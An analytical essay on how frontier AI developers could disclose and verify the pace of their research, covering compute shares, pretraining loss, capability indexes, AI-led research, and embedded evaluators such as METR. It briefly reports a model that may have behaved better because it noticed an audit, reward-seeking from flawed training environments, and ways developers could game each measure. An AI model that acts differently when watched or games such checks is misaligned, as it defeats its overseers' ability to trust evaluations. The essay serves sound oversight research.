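Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. Anthropic estimated that in the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two figures may overlap, since AI-driven research can also be safety work. Anthropic suggested that a pacing agreement might reserve some compute for safety or limit the share available to AI research agents.

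Both percentages are shares of research compute, so a rival would also want to know how much of the total goes to research. Anthropic's stock-market filing in October partly answers this. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that research took $4.1 billion and serving customers $2.7 billion, or about 60% and 40%. If research now takes two thirds of the compute, safety's 6% of research compute is 4% of the total. Dean and Larsen's imaginary company has much the same proportions before it slows down.

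These figures fall far short of VCAD. They cover one company and don't separate capabilities research from the rest. The split between research and customers is in dollars, not chip-hours. The safety and AI-driven shares cover a single week, so they can't show a change. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing, and the July figures could then serve as a baseline.

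A rise in the safety share wouldn't prove that the company had slowed, either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from its capabilities research. Capabilities are delayed only if the compute comes from capabilities research. Safety research that uses compute taken from customers may still be worthwhile. In Gan's baseline, when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this research reduces it to 51%, though that result depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. A company could follow Gan's advice and report a much larger safety share without slowing down at all.

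### How long a smaller share slows a company down

If a developer disclosed only the share of its compute that goes to research, others could miss a large increase in the amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024. But its total compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year. Half of the total at the end of 2025 was more than twice the total a year earlier, so OpenAI had far more compute for research.

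The same growth would offset a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year. If its compute grows at that rate and the share is cut from 66% to 20%, Anthropic would have as much compute for capabilities research after ten months as it had before the cut.

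Better algorithms would offset the cut even if the stock stayed the same. Going from 66% to 20% reduces research compute 3.3-fold. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the time until the smaller budget achieves as much as the old one is

ln 3.3 / ln 6 = 0.67 years,

or eight months. With a fourfold growth in compute as well, it takes four and a half months. The company is still behind where it would have been without the cut, but anyone who expected its research to stay at a third of its former strength would be disappointed.

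This arithmetic assumes that the efficiency gains continue at full speed, and they probably wouldn't, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour stays the same, a 3.3-fold cut in compute reduces the rate of progress to 58% of what it was. The sixfold yearly gain becomes 2.8-fold, and with a constant stock of chips, offsetting the cut takes 14 months instead of eight. If AI agents do nearly all the research and run on the same reduced budget, labour also falls 3.3-fold. The rate of progress then drops to 30%, and offsetting the cut takes about 26 months.

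So a compute cap slows research more as AI does more of it, provided the cap covers the compute the agents run on, as Dean and Larsen's definition does. The exponents come from a model and nobody has measured them precisely, but Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on the equation he chose. After allowing for the growth in research compute, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas METR had attributed 80% to it. If he is right, limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

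To hold progress down, a designer would have to tighten the cap over time or limit the absolute amount of research compute. Either way, the report should give totals in H100-equivalent hours as well as percentages.

### Where capabilities research begins and ends

All these calculations depend on which jobs count as capabilities research, and a company under a cap has a strong incentive to argue that a job doesn't. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two conditions for a definition. Restricting the work it covers should slow AI substantially, even when companies relabel or rearrange their projects to escape the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

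The simplest acceptable definition of capabilities research counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and outsiders can keep using the models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what AI can do. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI development. They also exclude jobs that use very little compute. This keeps the sorting manageable, but the cap will not cover a small experiment that turns up an important idea.

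Several kinds of work are hard to place:

- Safety research can make a model more useful. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks may also make it a better programmer. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research, which penalises some of the safety work that companies most want to do.
- Staff use the same coding agents to build a safety test and to speed up a training run, so the reviewer has to follow the links in the log to see where each agent's work went.
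- A conversation with a customer is ordinary business until the company trains on it. The example disclosure gives such conversations a row of their own for this reason.
- Some customers' terms forbid the company to keep transcripts. A reviewer can see how much compute those accounts used but can't read what they did with it, and one of them could be doing AI research for the company.

Dean and Larsen warn that mislabelling can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as teams learn which descriptions get a project approved. They recommend that each report state that the company is not doing capabilities research under another label or on outside compute. A company hiding such research would then be making a specific false statement in its report.

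If the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development prove too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop them. That would make cheating harder, but safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for the same 15 or 20% of compute, and the company would decide which to cut.

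## Disclosing results: training loss, capability scores and AI's share of research

With a limit on results, no one would have to sort jobs into capabilities research and everything else. If a company's best model has stopped improving, it doesn't matter what the company called the projects it cut. But someone would have to measure how good the model is. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how to do this, and both published figures that developers rarely share.

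### How pretraining loss works

OpenAI's preferred measure is pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. A model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss depends only on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those are p₁ to p_N, the loss is

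L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model given "I" assigns "really" a probability of 50%, then assigns "like" 80% and "chocolate" 25%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 0.77. A better model that raised "chocolate" to 40% would have a loss of 0.61.

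Researchers also call this number log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^L. For the first model it is about 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

The test text must be new to the model, because a model can predict memorised text without being any more capable. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion by OpenAI researchers, the company tests on its own codebase, which it knows is not public.

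### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model. GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37%, and the unreleased model assigned it 48%.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later training mainly puts that intelligence to use. He therefore expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well.

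Pachocki proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Davidmanheim (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI staff quickly said this was not yet a specific proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

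The data also suggested that a limit might soon matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, compared with about 17 months at the old rate.

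The evidence for the acceleration comes from only a few models since February. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, provides some evidence against this objection. He measured the loss of downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the three sets of results correlated strongly.

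Mowshowitz raises another difficulty, which is that training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own training losses or explain why it thought the measure was poor. Kaplan did both on December 4. He called OpenAI's disclosure valuable and loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit.

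Loss misses everything that a model learns in reinforcement learning. The best evidence is a set of models with similar losses and very different scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
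| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their capability scores from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the same holds for frontier developers, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a substantial slowdown. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and developers under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training.

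Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse than it should. It could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the text it was trained on. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it.

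Finally, Kaplan fears that a cap on pretraining would push developers to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. A badly designed scoring method can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than do the task as intended, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

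He also compared four Claude models that entered the later stages of training together. An automated audit scored their misbehaviour, with lower scores better:

- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

Scores improved with the size of the base model. But as Kaplan admits, four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. He also grants that OpenAI has reason to worry about pretraining, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. He replies that better pretraining would improve the monitors too. His evidence supports limiting more than pretraining alone, but it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pretraining.

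Anthropic's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds three measures:

- the capability of finished models
- their ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Embedded evaluators would test the unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new one for capabilities research. Kaplan's proposal covers much more than training loss but sets no numerical limits.

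Both plans mainly limit models, so they leave the software overhang in place. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and would rather cap compute.

### Why the two curves are hard to compare

Anthropic's best unreleased model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732. This does not mean Anthropic is three times better at predicting text, or even that it is ahead.

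Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage, the one that divides it into 150 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, and the one that divides it into 200 has a loss of 0.60. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a single limit on loss per token would restrain Anthropic first. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to test on matching texts, since some code is more predictable than other code. OpenAI's codebase is a good test partly because its rivals can't see it, which also means they can't test their own models on it.

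Percentage changes in loss are easier to compare between companies than the losses themselves, because a difference in tokens multiplies all of a company's losses by roughly the same factor, which cancels out. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 3.8% below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's is 5.1% below that of Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. These percentages are still only a rough guide, because every text contains some things that no model could predict, and the amount varies between texts. The safest comparison is between a company's current slope and its own earlier slope.

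To make its loss figures comparable across models, a company must keep the same test and the same way of dividing text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for this change.

A company could also appear to slow down or speed up just by changing which kind of date it reports. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 in November, almost as much in seven months as in the 14 months before. But Anthropic had not announced the November model, as it had Mythos Preview. Among the models it has announced or released, the loss has fallen only to 0.237 since April.

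### Capability indexes

A capability index scores finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model two units above a test's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI collects the scores of many models on many tests and finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best. This lets it compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that enough other models link them.

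Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to game than training loss, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. That is true of models on sale, but a company could lower an unreleased model's score by testing it with less time to think or with poorer tools, and no customer would notice. Differences in test settings already complicate Anthropic's own comparison, in which Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models ran in their public one.

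A shared limit would also require developers to use the same index. According to an unofficial summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method but added hundreds of tests, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores. OpenAI would have little reason to accept a limit based on its rival's private tests.

Capability scores are also imprecise. In a table of scores up to late 2025, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier was advancing by 16.6 points a year, so the range covers about five months of progress. A six-week delay amounts to about two points, which such an index could not reliably detect.

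The choice of tests can also change the measured trend. Epoch AI found that its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of programming tests that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. If so, a company could slow down on what the index tests while still advancing elsewhere.

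### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours.

The best models are now too capable for the test to measure precisely. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the range for Opus 4.6 spans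 more than a year of progress.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Grading work like this takes expert opinion, which is slow to collect and easier to dispute than whether a program runs.

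Test scores may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that others had extrapolated from capability scores with the companies' own data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on real work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but the comparison shows that at least two developers already collect a measure more relevant to a slowdown than test scores, and could report it regularly.

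### A speed limit without equal units

Limiting the rate of progress on any of these measures assumes that a one-point gain is the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI has this property. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but going from 50% to 60% on a test may be a much smaller advance, or a larger one, than going from 85% to 95%.

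A capability index has the same problem, because the distances between scores depend on its S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the data as well. Time horizons have it too. If each extra hour were an equal step, Lewis notes, the advance from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be bigger than all previous progress. Counting in doublings is more sensible, but those steps aren't equal either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

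Lewis does accept that the scales put models in roughly the right order. That is enough for a rule like "no model above 190 until we have better monitors", but "no more than ten points a year" also requires the points to be equal units. Otherwise the rule will become stricter or looser over time without anyone deciding that it should. In this respect, Pachocki's common limits are easier to defend than a speed limit. Developers could still agree on a speed limit and revise it as they learned how much capability a point represented, although each revision would reopen the negotiation.

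### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic also published a measure of who does its research. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The method, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it, had three steps:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
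2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most specific.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy).

The 26% covers work at level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Nothing reached level 5. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, so over 60% was collaborative but fell short of Claude leading. Anthropic used its own models to classify the work, and a slightly looser definition of leading could move a good deal of it into level 4.

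AI's share of a company's research is a better measure of how close the company is to recursive self-improvement than of how fast its research is moving. If Anthropic halved all its research, Claude might still lead 26% of it. Estimating how much AI speeds up research requires other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative about this. But a fall in the share would be a useful sign that a company had stopped letting new models work on their successors.

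Pachocki's limits would lift when monitoring improved, so developers would also have to report on monitoring. Anthropic has begun to do so. In August its real-time monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of them. These figures cover what the monitors caught, but a milestone for lifting the limits would have to depend on how much they missed. A company can estimate that only by planting bad behaviour and seeing whether the monitors find it.

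### Models that nobody outside has used

Anthropic's December figures show how much an outsider would miss by testing only released models. Fable 5.2, which had been released, scored 179.4 on the company's capability index, while Anthropic had an unreleased model at 181.8 in September and another at 186.3 in November. The 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the November model is larger than the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. In early December, customers still had no model as capable as the one Anthropic was running internally in September.

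A company could also appear to slow down by releasing models less often while its staff used better, unreleased ones to do research. To prevent this, a report would have to cover every model from the end of its training, or at the latest from the day staff first used it, and give that date. Loss has an advantage here because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

No single measure detects every kind of slowdown, and each leaves a developer some way to look slower than it is:

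| Measure | Slowing it can detect | What it can miss | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and sizes of large training runs | Later or smaller runs | Better algorithms and small experiments | Announce an early date, then "delay" to the real one |
| Compute allocation | Less compute for capabilities research | More efficient research | Label capabilities work as something else |
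| Pretraining loss | Slower progress in pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the base model predict the test text badly |
| Capability index | Slower progress in finished models | Delays of a few weeks, and research not yet in a model | Test unreleased models on weak settings |
| Time horizon | A long slowdown on tasks with clear answers | Delays of a few months, and work that needs judgment | Use weak settings, or underestimate how long people take |
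| AI-led share of research | Less reliance on AI to build AI | The total amount and speed of research | Put people nominally in charge, or redraw the categories |
| Release dates | Fewer or later products | Everything staff do with unreleased models | Keep the best models internal |

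## Choosing who receives the figures

Any of these measures can mislead someone who sees only the number. Someone who could also read the job logs and question the engineers would be harder to fool, but no company wants to give a competitor such access. Whoever designs an arrangement therefore has to decide who sees the secrets and give everyone else a reason to believe what that person reports.

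| Recipient | What it can confirm | What it may pass on | Money and access | Why a rival might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Whether the figures are plausible, but not whether they are complete | Whatever the agreement allows | They pay their own way, and access lasts as long as both sides keep disclosing | They see the figures themselves |
| A third party | Whatever the developer lets it inspect | Its conclusions, after redactions | Donors or clients pay, and the developer can end access | Its reputation and its candour about the limits on its work |
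| A government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Usually little, to protect trade secrets | Public money or fees set by law, and access by right | Officials can punish false reports |
| The public | Little directly, though many people can look for mistakes | Everything | Developers choose what to publish unless a law requires it | Anyone can examine the evidence |

### Telling rivals directly

If Anthropic sent its figures straight to OpenAI, they would arrive at once, and neither company would have to pay or trust an intermediary. OpenAI would also be a good judge of the figures, since a company that has trained a similar model knows roughly what the training requires. But the figures could also help OpenAI compete. If they showed that Anthropic had reached the same capability with half the compute, OpenAI would know that a better method existed and was worth looking for. Competitors who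 exchange plans may also break competition law.

The leading developers already have one agreement to share information with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its member firms had signed it. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI was not a member. The agreement covers flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company that finds a new way to trick models into helping with a biological weapon can warn the others.

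The agreement doesn't cover chips, training schedules or the pace of research. A warning about a dangerous capability might reveal that an unreleased model was further along than rivals thought, but that would be a side effect. Sharing is also easier when the subject is a common threat, because a company loses little by telling its competitors about an attack but could lose a great deal by telling them when its next training run starts. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves, but neither had made publication conditional on the other's.

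### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

A third party can see a developer's secrets and pass on only its own conclusions. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2026, when it gave six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. A rival would need that same compute and training information to confirm a slowdown.

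The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are an improvement on those for METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, when Anthropic could review and edit the text of the summary, dated September 1 (METR, 2026).

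OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the areas it will examine.
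- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and intends to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

None of the four is measuring how fast OpenAI is improving its models or how it divides its compute, so even excellent reports from them could leave a rival not knowing whether OpenAI had slowed down.

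Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one assessor's terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for compute and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce will publish these requests and whether OpenAI granted them. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. It can also ask its assessors to delay publishing. Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report.

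Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. This is a serious gap for a slowdown, because those may be the company's best models.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another unusual restriction that Apollo Research has accepted. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Under a pacing agreement, an engineer's remark that a training run had started early might be the first sign of cheating. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, a rival would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

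Altman promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Nightingale researchers thought this could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

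### A test case: METR's November assessment

METR's November 5 report on Anthropic is the closest thing so far to an outside check on a developer's pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

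AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower. It concerned capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR called the estimate highly uncertain. These are its figures, as multiples of the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis | Estimated rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
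| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although they saw "signs of life".

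Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this report Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than the one it described in October. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could describe this material only in general terms and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

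An earlier review went more smoothly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions and thought that revealing them would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. The different subjects of the two reviews probably explain much of the difference. A company can often show that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, and do so without explaining how it built the model, but evidence about how quickly its methods are improving is much closer to a description of those methods.

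### What a rival could conclude

Suppose OpenAI reads the published report to find out whether Anthropic has slowed down. It learns that a competent outsider who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic thinks the company has been speeding up. OpenAI can also interpret the 1.4 slightly better than other readers can, because it knows how closely it tunes its own models to tests.

Readers couldn't use the report to detect a short slowdown, because the estimate of 1.9 is an average over about a year. If Anthropic had advanced at that rate for 46 weeks and then stopped for six, the average for the year would have been 1.9 × 46/52, or about 1.7. That is well within METR's interval, so a complete halt as long as the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's internal records might have revealed a halt, and METR could have reported it without publishing the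 records, but nobody had asked METR to verify one.

METR planned one check that a pacing agreement would need, on how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped it midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. In a September post on measuring the pace of development, Anthropic had said that embedded evaluators would monitor key metrics such as the ones it was publishing, which included compute allocation. It may still allow this. But if a developer agreed to cap capabilities research and then cancelled the audit, its rivals would have good reason to stop complying.

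METR's work did correct the public record on another point. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In an unpublished version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival that had only Anthropic's public statement would have thought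 the company was further from that threshold than it may have been.

A rival might also trust METR more because it has criticised Anthropic before. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

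Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Their daily routines are fairly similar. Both work on the premises, see confidential records and talk to staff, so they can notice problems that a company's formal reports leave out.

METR's powers are very different from those of a US bank examiner. The examiner has a legal right to inspect a bank's affairs, and the regulator can order changes, impose fines and remove executives. The bank can't cancel an examination. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the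 November assessment, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Gyges is right about authority, and the cancelled compute check shows why it matters. The charge that METR depends on Anthropic is weaker when applied to money. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it takes no fees from Anthropic for these assessments. It does depend on Anthropic for access. It acknowledged in November that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, but it criticised them in this case anyway.

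Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators, which could make their access harder to revoke. But people with legal powers don't always use them. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Bank-style supervision wouldn't give developers mutual disclosure, because examiners' findings are confidential and a US bank may not publish its own supervisory rating. Banks follow the rules without seeing each other's records because they expect the regulator to enforce the same rules on everyone. This would suit a slowdown in which a government sets a limit and punishes violations. Without such a government, developers need an evaluator that can share some of its findings with their rivals.

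### What governments receive

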